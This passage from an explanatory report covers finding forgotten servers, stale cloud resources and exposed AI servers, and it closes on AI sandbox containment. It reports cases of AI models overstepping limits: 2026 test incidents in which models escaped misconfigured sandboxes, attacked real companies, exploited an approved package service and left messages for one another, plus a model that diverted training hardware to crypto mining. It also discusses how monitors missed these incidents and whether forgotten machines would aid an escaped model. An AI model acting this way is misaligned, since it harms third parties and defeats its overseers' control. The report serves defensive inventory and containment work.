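**Trial switch-off.** If no owner turns up, the organisation can switch the machine off and wait for complaints. Microsoft's engineers called this a "scream test" and used it about a decade ago while preparing to move the company's own systems to the cloud, because they had no good inventory and didn't always know who owned a server. According to Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters*, software sorted the servers into five groups by how busy they were, from "frozen" to "on fire". Staff then gradually shut down the functions of frozen and cold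 servers until an owner responded.

Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* reports that engineers expected to find a few unused machines but found that about 15 per cent of all machines were unused. This is lower than Koomey and Taylor's 25 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. A server can show some activity that nobody would miss, and a server with no activity for six months may still have an owner who wants to keep it.

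A trial switch-off can break something, and if it is too short, it can make a needed machine look unused. Microsoft found machines that people needed for only a few days a month or at busy times of the year, and a server that prepares an annual report could stay off for eleven months before anyone complained. A lack of complaints also doesn't prove that a machine was harmless, because an intruder or an employee with a hidden server is unlikely to report the outage.

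If a server shows any sign of a break-in, it is safer to disconnect the network cable first and leave the power on. Switching the machine off erases its working memory, which can hold evidence of what an intruder did. Inside Privacy reports that CISA, in guidance from June 2026, tells agencies investigating such cases to save this data early. Disconnecting the cable also prompts most of the complaints from legitimate users that switching the machine off would.

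### How often organisations have to look

CISA and CIS both set intervals for this work. CISA's directives bind civilian federal agencies, while CIS publishes recommendations that any organisation can adopt.

| Rule | Task | Interval or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CISA directive 23-01 | Automated search for machines | Every 7 days |
| CISA directive 23-01 | Start a new scan for security weaknesses | Every 14 days |
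| CIS Control 1 | Active network scan | Daily |
| CIS Control 1 | Check DHCP logs and passive monitoring | Weekly |
| CIS Control 1 | Deal with unauthorised machines | Weekly |
| CIS Control 1 | Review the whole inventory | Every 6 months |
| CISA directive 26-02 | List unsupported edge devices | Within 3 months |
| CISA directive 26-02 | Remove devices that were already unsupported | Within 12 months |
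| CISA directive 26-02 | Replace all the unsupported devices identified | Within 18 months |
| CISA directive 26-02 | Set up continuous discovery | Within 24 months |

CISA's Directive 23-01 took effect in April 2023. Its weekly search for machines has to cover at least all the IPv4 addresses an agency uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecurityWeek quotes the permitted methods, which include scanning, monitoring traffic and searching logs. Each agency can choose among them, so two agencies can both comply and still miss different machines. The scan required every 14 days looks for weaknesses on the machines already found. Large agencies can't always finish one in time, but CISA requires them to start the next one anyway.

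The directive covers everything with a network address, including printers and cameras, but excludes short-lived software environments and networks with no physical connection to any other. CISA adds that agencies often wrongly believe a network is isolated in this way. An agency that makes this mistake may leave a whole network out of its weekly search. A laboratory whose network really is isolated needs its own search, since the directive doesn't require one there.

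CIS advises all organisations to keep an inventory and deal with unauthorised machines every week, but only those at the upper two of its three levels to scan the network. An organisation at the lowest level, which is for those with simpler needs, could follow this advice and still have no automatic way of noticing a new machine.

CIS also scores the inventory by the share of discovered machines that are on the list. If a search finds 1,050 machines and 980 are listed, the score is 93 per cent and the other 70 need an explanation. CIS calls this score "accuracy", although it is closer to what nuclear inspectors call completeness. CIS uses "completeness" for the share of entries with all their details filled in, but its printed formula divides the number of months since the last update by the number of entries, which must be a misprint.

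A poor search can make the first score look better. If a scanner reaches only half the network and finds 500 machines, 495 of them listed, the score rises to 99 per cent. The score therefore needs a description of which networks and rooms the search covered. Auditors use other methods to estimate how many machines no search found.

Directive 26-02, from February 2026, covers edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls between an organisation's network and the internet. CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines an unsupported device as one whose manufacturer no longer looks for defects or supplies fixes. The deadlines in the table come from Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices*. Agencies had to list their unsupported devices by about May 2026, but have until early 2028 to set up continuous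 discovery. Removing known dangers first makes sense, but a forgotten router missing from the first list could stay in place for two years unless the agency finds it some other way. The weekly searches under directive 23-01 may find it, and CISA, FBI and NCSC also advise organisations to scan for undocumented edge devices.

In June 2026 CISA also directed agencies, under directive 26-04, to continuously identify and tag every machine they own that is reachable from the internet, according to Inside Privacy. This should help with exposed machines, but it wouldn't cover an unlisted server that can be reached only from inside the network.

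### The unlisted computer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs missions such as the Mars rovers for NASA, under a contract with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). JPL required every device that could connect to its network to be listed in a central database, and allowed only registered and approved devices to use the internal network. Staff scanned the whole network at least once a month.

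In April 2018 JPL discovered that an attacker had been inside its network for about ten months. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019) traces the entry to a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, connected without authorisation. The attacker, who also used an outside partner's account, reached two of JPL's three main networks and took about 500 megabytes of data in 23 files. Two of the files contained export-controlled information about the Mars Science Laboratory mission.

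The breach also affected the Johnson Space Center, which handles human spaceflight. Johnson disconnected from the gateway it shared with JPL in May 2018 because its staff feared that the attacker could reach their systems too. It reconnected in November, but as of March 2019 it was still not using all of the communications data because of doubts about the data's reliability.

The attacker got in through the Raspberry Pi and could then move between the systems of JPL's partners because JPL had not separated them from each other. One of the four compromised systems had also missed a security update. With better separation, the attacker would probably have done much less harm, even with the same unlisted computer on the network.

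JPL's monthly scans should have given it about ten chances to find the device. The Inspector General doesn't report whether the scans missed the device or detected it and nobody acted. Scanning more often would help only if the scanner could detect the device and somebody compared the results with the database.

That comparison would have been difficult, because the database was unreliable. JPL had 26,714 computer systems, including 3,511 servers. The auditors picked 13 systems from other sources, including scans by the Department of Homeland Security, and could not properly trace four of them in JPL's register of systems that outsiders could reach. JPL then created a record for one, corrected the records of two others and cut off outside access to the fourth. The auditors chose the 13 by judgement, not at random, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of JPL's systems had bad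 records.

The interviews help explain the errors. Eight of the eleven administrators responsible for these systems kept their own spreadsheets and copied the information into the central database from time to time. One said that the database's update function sometimes failed, and that he later forgot to enter the device. Records of who was responsible for systems were also out of date. Of JPL's 153 open waivers excusing systems from security rules, 54 belonged to people who no longer worked there.

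The private spreadsheets could have helped a search, since they probably listed machines that the database lacked. The Inspector General recommended that administrators update the database and that JPL's security group check regularly that they did, and NASA agreed.

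## Finding stale cloud resources and exposed AI servers

Rented cloud machines run in the provider's data centre, so a customer can't find them by walking round a server room. In one respect, though, they are easier to find than physical servers, because the provider keeps track of them for billing and a customer can get a full list of what is running in any account it controls. But the customer has to know which accounts to check, and the provider doesn't know what each machine is for or whether anyone still needs it.

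### How cloud resources lose their owners

Buying a physical server usually leaves records of the order, invoice and delivery, but anyone with the right login can create a cloud machine in minutes. *8 Million Requests Later*, a 2025 study by the security company watchTowr, blames this ease for people treating internet infrastructure as "easy come, easy go" and setting it up without thinking about who will look after it.

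Cloud machines lose their owners when staff leave or projects end, just as physical servers do. Closing a former employee's login doesn't switch off the machines created with it. Customers can tag each resource with its owner's name, but they often don't. Some accounts are also outside the central organisation. For example, a researcher who doesn't want to wait for approval might open one with a company credit card, and the IT department might never hear of it.

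AI agents have added another cause, because they can create machines themselves. In May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and told it to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run mostly on small rented servers. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by Lan Tian, a network engineer who takes part in DN42, describes the incident. The operator has left no detailed account.

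The agent chose to use five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, creating duplicates each time. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30, a bill it later reduced to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

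The operator found these machines quickly because they were expensive. If the agent had rented one $5 server and left it running, the operator might not have noticed for years. Switching off an agent doesn't switch off the machines it has created. A single case can't show how often agents leave machines behind, but this one shows that an agent can create machines its operator never chose and doesn't know about.

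People also forget AI agents. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days but still had their passwords and connections. Someone outside the organisation could start about a quarter of these dormant agents. Arrakis's chief executive said nobody removes an unused agent because "in most companies nobody owns it".

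### Counting abandoned addresses and buckets

Most research on stale cloud resources has looked at what remains on the public internet after a customer gives up a resource. One common leftover is a record in the domain name system (DNS), which links a name such as reports.example.com to a machine's address. When a customer stops renting the machine, the provider can give its address to someone else. Unless somebody deletes the DNS record, the old name will then lead to a stranger's machine. Researchers call this a dangling record. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) notes that such records become more common partly because cloud machines are short-lived, and that they can last indefinitely because site owners often forget to remove them.

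*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) summarises several earlier counts:

| Where researchers looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| 130 million domains pointing to cloud addresses | More than 700,000 pointed to addresses that were free to rent |
| Domains of cloud machines that customers had given up | 13,532 potentially vulnerable domains |
| The million most popular domains | About 10,000 subdomains with dangling records |

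The first count is about 0.5 per cent of the domains examined. The three studies covered different sets of domains, so the lower figures in the later studies don't mean the problem has shrunk.

Researchers usually sent test messages to each cloud address and treated a record as dangling if nothing answered. This method can wrongly flag a working machine behind a firewall, which may not answer. It can also miss an outdated record if another customer has already rented the address, because that customer's machine will answer.

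A dangling record remains after its machine has gone, so these counts can't be used to estimate how many forgotten machines are still running. They do show that people often remove a machine without deleting its DNS record. An organisation's own DNS records can also help it find forgotten machines, because each record that leads to a live address leads to a machine that somebody once wanted.

watchTowr looked at abandoned storage buckets. A bucket is a named space for files on a provider's servers, and programs can fetch the files through a web address. After a customer deleted a bucket at AWS, anyone could register the same name. From November 2024, watchTowr searched for references to deleted buckets that had probably belonged to governments, large companies or major open-source projects. It registered about 150 of them and logged the requests that arrived.

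Over two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests, an average of about 900 per bucket per day. The requests came from government and military networks, banks, universities and others, and many were for software updates, ready-to-run programs or virtual machine images. Anyone else who had registered the names could have sent back malicious files. In The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*, Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, compared the situation to buying a house and getting the previous owners' mail.

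watchTowr chose buckets that many people were likely to have used, so the study doesn't show how common abandoned buckets are or how much traffic a typical one gets. Its individual cases are more informative. One bucket had held releases of Emscripten, a programming tool. The project removed the link from its documentation in March 2015, yet computers were still requesting programs from the bucket about nine years later. Another had held Houseparty, a social app that stopped working in 2021, and requests for it came from almost 3,000 addresses.

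### The dormant system at Optus

In September 2022 an attacker obtained the personal data of about 9.5 million current and former customers of Optus, an Australian telecoms company. ACMA, the country's communications regulator, sued Optus over the breach. It alleged in its court filing that the data came through a customer information interface that was connected to the internet but "dormant and not in use", as quoted in iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*. Optus said it would defend the case, so the dates below are the regulator's allegations.

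| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The domain falls out of use |
| September 2018 | A coding error weakens its access controls |
| 2020 | The interface becomes reachable from the internet |
| August 2021 | Optus finds the error on its main website and fixes it only there |
| 17–20 September 2022 | The attacker takes the data |
| 21 September 2022 | Optus takes the interface offline |

The 2017 date comes from *Optus domain unsecured for four years led to data breach* (Clark, 2024). *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* (Abbott, 2024) quotes the filing's statement that the domain sat "dormant and vulnerable to attack for two years". These are consistent if the two years run from 2020, when outsiders could first reach the domain.

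If the allegations are right, Optus knew about the error a year before the breach and knew how to fix it. A list of every internet-facing system and the code it used would have shown a second place that needed the same repair. Optus could also have switched the interface off instead of repairing it, since ACMA says that nobody needed it.

ACMA describes the attack as simple trial and error, but Optus says the attacker imitated normal customer activity and switched between tens of thousands of addresses to avoid detection. That disguise should have been of little use on a system with no customers. An alarm triggered by any request would probably have caught the attack, but someone would first have had to record that the system was dormant.

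Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, brought a second case in August 2025. The first piece of advice to other organisations in *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus* is to make clear who owns and is responsible for each internet-facing domain.

### AI servers that anyone can reach

Researchers have also counted AI servers left open to the internet. Most of this work concerns Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a long-term study of such servers, notes that the program has no built-in way to check who is connecting. A stranger who reaches an open server can use, add or delete models. AWS and another cloud company, DigitalOcean, offer packages that install Ollama in one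 click, so setting up a server takes little knowledge.

*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by the security company SentinelLABS with Censys, which scans the internet, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Far fewer were open at any one time. The researchers saw 36 per cent of the servers only once, while about 23,000, or 13 per cent, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for about three quarters of all observations. The total may include some machines more than once, because home internet providers sometimes change their customers' addresses.

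A scan can't show whether an open server was forgotten, opened on purpose, or opened by an owner who didn't understand the setting. The 23,000 persistent servers are probably the best place to look for forgotten ones, but many of them must be in regular use.

Most of the models were small. The most common size, on 26 per cent of the servers, was 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72 per cent of the model formats used about 4 bits per weight. At 4 bits per weight, a model of 14 billion weights takes up about 7 GB, which fits on a gaming graphics card. The researchers recorded models and not chips, so their data don't show the servers' total computing capacity, and a powerful machine could be running a small model. Still, the study gives little reason to think that the open servers include much of the hardware needed for the largest models.

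Working out who owns the servers is difficult. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 16 to 19 per cent of them, depending on the method, and describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The share with no identifiable owner is probably much higher, because 32 per cent of the servers were in large companies' clouds, where the cloud company can look up which customer rents a server but an outside researcher can't.

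Scans can also mistake other programs for model servers. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) counted a server only if its replies showed both the right program and an actual model, because an open connection on the usual port was not enough evidence. It confirmed one open Ollama server among the routers and similar devices it examined on IPv6. Such devices rarely run language models, so this result provides almost no evidence about the rest of IPv6.

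People are already trying to misuse exposed AI servers. The security company Symantec set up a decoy unprotected server, and in summer 2026 the operators of an attack tool sent it their complete instructions. According to Markovic's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the tool uses the hijacked model to plan and direct break-ins, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The server's owner pays for the computing, and the attackers avoid being banned by a commercial AI provider.

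The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most requests were searches for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed settings files. One attacker can use many addresses, so the number of addresses can exceed the number of attackers. The decoy never ran the instructions it received, so the figures measure attempts, not successful hijackings. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them*, which also draws on a decoy, describes the threat as growing rapidly.

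A hijacked server can be on its owner's inventory but listed incorrectly, for example as an idle test machine when someone else is using it to plan break-ins.

### What low GPU use can reveal

An increase in activity can reveal a hijacked machine, but how well this works depends on how busy machines normally are. Cast AI (2026) reports that across the Kubernetes clusters it analysed, average utilisation was 5 per cent for GPUs, 8 per cent for ordinary processors and 20 per cent for memory. Kubernetes is software that distributes programs across a group of machines.

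The 5 per cent figure is a poor guide to AI computing as a whole, even though the sample covered tens of thousands of clusters at three cloud providers, with GPU data up to April 2026. Cast AI sells software that reduces this kind of waste, and its *2026 State of Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026) explains that the data come from organisations that had not yet switched on the company's automation. As with Koomey and Taylor's sites, a vendor's customers may not be typical, and a large AI developer that runs its own clusters may look quite different.

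The 5 per cent average also doesn't measure abandonment. It could mean that 5 GPUs in 100 work constantly and the other 95 do nothing, or that all 100 work for 72 minutes a day. Even a GPU that is idle this week may belong to a team that needs it next week and doesn't want to give it up while GPUs are scarce.

Low use makes unauthorised work easier to spot on a single machine but harder to spot in a cluster-wide average. Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs at 5 per cent average utilisation, and an intruder takes over 50 idle ones and runs them at full load. The average rises to 10 per cent, which still looks like ordinary waste and would not trigger a cluster-wide alarm set at 80 per cent. But comparing each GPU's load with its own past load would clearly show 50 of them jumping from 0 to 100 per cent.

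An intruder could spread the work thinly over all 1,000 GPUs to avoid such a jump. Memory would then be a better clue than load, because a loaded model takes up memory even while nobody is using it. A GPU with 60 GB of memory in use and no approved job needs an explanation, even at 2 per cent load. Neither check helps if the owner approved the job but described it wrongly.

### Searching accounts and bills

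A cloud search can start with the bills, because somebody pays for almost every rented machine. Card statements and expense claims are especially useful because they can reveal accounts the IT department doesn't know about. Small charges are easy to miss, however. watchTowr spent a little over $400 on its 150 buckets, including logging, or about $3 each. Machines running on free trial credit may not appear on a bill until the credit runs out.

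Budget alarms that rely on AWS cost data can also be late, because those data can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ. A three-person agency that usually paid $10 to $15 a month received a $14,000 charge for one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run AI models on Bedrock, an AWS service. AWS runs the models on its own machines, so the theft would not have changed the agency's list of machines. Activity logs record a new machine or a request to a model within minutes, so an alarm on those events is much faster than one on spending.

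The next step is to list all the accounts. Large providers let a customer group its accounts under one organisation, so that an administrator can list every account and its resources. Accounts outside the group will be missing, so the list needs to be checked against the company's payments to cloud providers. Even within the group, a search limited to the regions the company normally uses can miss a machine that a person or an AI agent created in another region.

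Owner tags then help sort the results. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026) offers AWS customers an AI agent that looks for untagged resources, idle resources and missing budget alarms. A tag can also be out of date, so a company should compare the names with its current staff list. The company can refuse to create machines without a tag, but people in a hurry will type "test" or "admin" to get past the check. If an agent creates a machine, the tag should name the person who started the agent.

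InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own account and blocking large machine types in that account. This is mainly to limit damage, but a separate account also makes machines easier to trace, because everything in it must have been created by that agent or by someone who stole its login.

A machine with an expiry date stops unless someone renews it, instead of running forgotten until someone notices it. Expiry dates suit two-week trials and machines that agents create. They work less well for systems that people need once a year, and owners who get too many reminders may renew everything without looking.

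Last-use logs record when someone last logged in to a machine, opened a file or ran an agent. How many of these count as dormant depends on the cut-off. In the Arrakis data, 76 per cent of agents had not run in 60 days, but only 44 per cent had not run in 180. Some agents run every quarter, so a 60-day cut-off would wrongly mark them as dormant. A 180-day cut-off would avoid that mistake but would still mark a yearly job as dormant.

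An abandoned resource can also look busy in the logs. Some of watchTowr's buckets had gone years without an owner and would still have passed any test of recent use, as would a hijacked AI server. It is therefore worth recording who uses a resource and for what, as well as when.

Scans from outside an organisation's network don't depend on its own list of machines, so they can find an exposed server that everyone there has forgotten. They miss everything that outsiders can't reach, which should include most machines that hold model weights. Cloud providers reassign addresses, so a server found at an organisation's old address may belong to another customer. The organisation should check the address against its current accounts before acting.

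### Deleting without breaking something

Deleting a cloud resource takes seconds and can be impossible to undo. Jamison's agent finds waste and also writes clean-up commands, and a person should check each command before running it. Stopping a machine but keeping its disk is a safer first step, like the trial switch-off of a physical server.

A bucket needs more care, because outsiders may depend on it without the owner knowing. Other people's software still used Emscripten's bucket after its developers had stopped using it. An owner can empty a public bucket but keep its name, which costs almost nothing and stops anyone else from registering the name. The request log will then show who still needs the files. Anyone giving up a rented address should delete its DNS record first, so that the name never points to a stranger's machine.

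Many administrators back up a disk before deleting it, in case the deletion is a mistake. If the disk holds model weights, the backup is another copy that someone has to list, guard and eventually delete.

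## Checking that an AI system's environment is really closed

Developers test AI models in sandboxes, groups of computers that should have no outside connections, or only a few approved ones. When a test measures how well a model can break into computers, the developer usually switches off the safeguards that would block such work, so preventing harm depends mostly on the sandbox. Whether the sandbox is closed depends on the machines in it, the network routes out of them, and the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that a program running there can use.

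A sandbox is closed if no chain of routes leads from the model's machine to the outside. Engineers often check this against their own records, so one wrong entry can mislead them. A test network recorded as isolated is open if one old server on it also connects to the office network. A forgotten credential can also open a sandbox. If someone leaves a cloud key on a disk in the sandbox, and the network allows connections to the cloud provider, a program that finds the key can create machines outside.

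Small errors matter more when checking that a sandbox is closed than when reporting computing capacity. A company that leaves 1 per cent of its accelerators off a report understates its total by about 1 per cent. Suppose a sandbox depends on 200 entries, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in a way that opens a route out. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one open route is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent.

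In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests.

### One open route at a testing company

All four companies used Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models before release. Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve hidden text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment did have access. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says that neither knew about the access at the time. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular's chief executive,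 Dan Lahav, similarly said the isolation controls were not configured for the tests.

Anthropic eventually found four incidents:

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has published only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
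| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed these break-ins as they happened. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three of the four incidents by the next day. The earliest of these dated from April, so the error had gone unnoticed for about three months.

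Anthropic took longer to find the incident with Opus 4.6, which happened in January and was discovered in August. The July review had covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic explained in September that, to save time, it had relied on an AI agent to search for these runs, and the agent had missed a set that also had access. Staff found the missing runs while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

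Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. Trying to load a web page from inside Irregular's environment before the first test would probably have revealed the open route in seconds.

The other three AI companies had the same problem. In May, Google's model Gemini broke into three companies' systems by guessing passwords or using ones it found in public. Google says that Gemini stopped in each case when it realised that it had reached a real company. An Irregular spokesperson said that all the affected developers had been told by late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), so about two months passed before anyone noticed. The public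 learned of the break-ins only on 18 September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, says that the four AI companies disclosed a single problem separately, with Google last.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that the model had exploited a security flaw in an outside company's service, and that Irregular called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had described. OpenAI also reported a case at Irregular, separate from the incident that had prompted Anthropic's review. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, so the model attacked a real website. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident began with the same kind of coincidence, possibly because both companies used the same exercise.

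One wrong setting at a supplier therefore affected four developers. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. If any of the four customers had run that check and told Irregular, the warning could have protected the other three as well.

Lahav said that Irregular corrected the setting on the day it learned of the problem. According to a person who spoke to Semafor, the firm has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests and will restore it only when it has a new process for containing them. But Irregular also argues that fully testing a model's hacking abilities requires some internet access, CyberScoop reports. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to question the company's containment and its ability to detect such behaviour as it happens.

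### How much the wrong label explains

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. The models had been given false information about their environment, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

By September the company had changed its mind and thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer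 models did so in about 30 per cent.

The wrong label was still a necessary cause, since Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened in an isolated environment. The model's behaviour affected how much harm the open route did. The newer models' figure of 30 per cent is also far too high to rely on good behaviour instead of a closed sandbox.

A false description of the environment can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Based on the model's reasoning, the monitor classified the environment as simulated and so detected no real harm. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

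### A flaw in a service inside the boundary

The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July began in its own research environment, where it was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. The packages came through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Models working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

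OpenAI published a technical report in August that sets out the dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run reach the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team notices some unauthorised access at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run but advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails, and staff discover that agents have gained administrator access |
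| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face break-in |

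The decisive alarm came 54 days after the first internet access, or 11 days after the second round of access began. But people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team had seen some of the agents' messages to one another in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI needed someone who was responsible for the environment and heard about every alarm in it, because better network records would not have fixed this problem.

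OpenAI's description of the network was accurate but incomplete. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, and Artifactory was an approved service, but Artifactory needed the internet to download packages. The sandbox was therefore indirectly connected to the internet. Even though nobody knew of the flaw in Artifactory, a record of where each approved service could connect would have shown that a single flaw there might let agents reach the internet. Many research jobs also shared one set of Artifactory credentials, which agents used to leave messages for one another and, later, as a step towards administrator access.

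OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. It now prohibits high-risk jobs from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service, and puts two separate layers of network controls around them. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported that when the review began, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward.

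### Wrong label, software flaw or forgotten machine

The cases fall into different groups according to what let the model out:

| Case | Main cause | What led to its discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents | Environment wrongly treated as isolated | Anthropic's review of old transcripts |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google at Irregular | The same error | Notice from Irregular, prompted by Anthropic's review |
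| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in an approved service | Security alarms at OpenAI and Hugging Face's own investigation |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so this case belongs in neither group. The network was set up as intended, and the problem was how the model used it.

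None of the published accounts traces an incident to a forgotten machine, but OpenAI's technical report describes several other leftovers that made matters worse. In June, agents gained administrator access through an old Artifactory feature for renewing credentials. On 19 July, a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible, but six days later it found another version still running with little traffic. A complete inventory of machines could still have missed all three leftovers, because they were a feature, some files and a running model.

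Misconfigured sandboxes are probably more common than the disclosed incidents suggest. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Alibaba's ROME model misused machines that its developers knew about. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes how the model, without being asked, diverted some of its training hardware to cryptocurrency mining and opened a connection to an outside address. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary intruder or a badly configured network, but when they compared the times of the alarms with the training logs, they found that the model's own actions were responsible. An accurate list of machines wouldn't have prevented this,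 because the servers were where they should have been. The firewall helped because it monitored their traffic directly instead of relying on a description of what they were doing.

### Whether forgotten machines would help an escaped model

Several tests measure whether a model could obtain computing resources and copy itself. In AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 of the 20 groups. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gave success rates above 60 per cent for two leading models in simplified self-replication tests, compared with about 5 per cent for models from 2023. These tests predate most of the models in the 2026 incidents, so current models would probably do better.

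Forgotten servers could be useful to an escaped model because they often lack security updates and nobody monitors them. The 2026 incidents support part of this argument. According to Anthropic, its models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the victims did not notice. The OpenAI agents used a poorly protected application on another company's cloud service as a base for further attacks, and stored files in a stranger's account. An old server with no accelerator could have served both purposes. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials during its response, but nobody would do that for a forgotten server, so the agents might have kept access to it for longer.

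The argument is much weaker if the model needs computing power to run a copy of itself, because few forgotten machines are likely to have accelerators. Active cloud accounts are probably an easier source, as the DN42 agent's large machines and the thefts of AWS keys suggest. Exposed AI servers are another source, although most of the ones researchers have found run small models. Credentials for active services also played a large part in the 2026 break-ins. For example, the OpenAI agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a single public dataset. However, the provider or whoever pays the bill may notice an escaped model's use of rented machines.

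These incidents can't settle the question, since the models were trying to complete a test and didn't need a permanent place to run. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself out of the test environment in the three incidents it described in July. But the evidence so far suggests that forgotten machines would be more useful for hiding and for reaching other systems than for computing power. For containment, a forgotten server next to the sandbox is a more immediate concern than thousands elsewhere on the internet, because it may provide the first step out.

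### A check to run before each test

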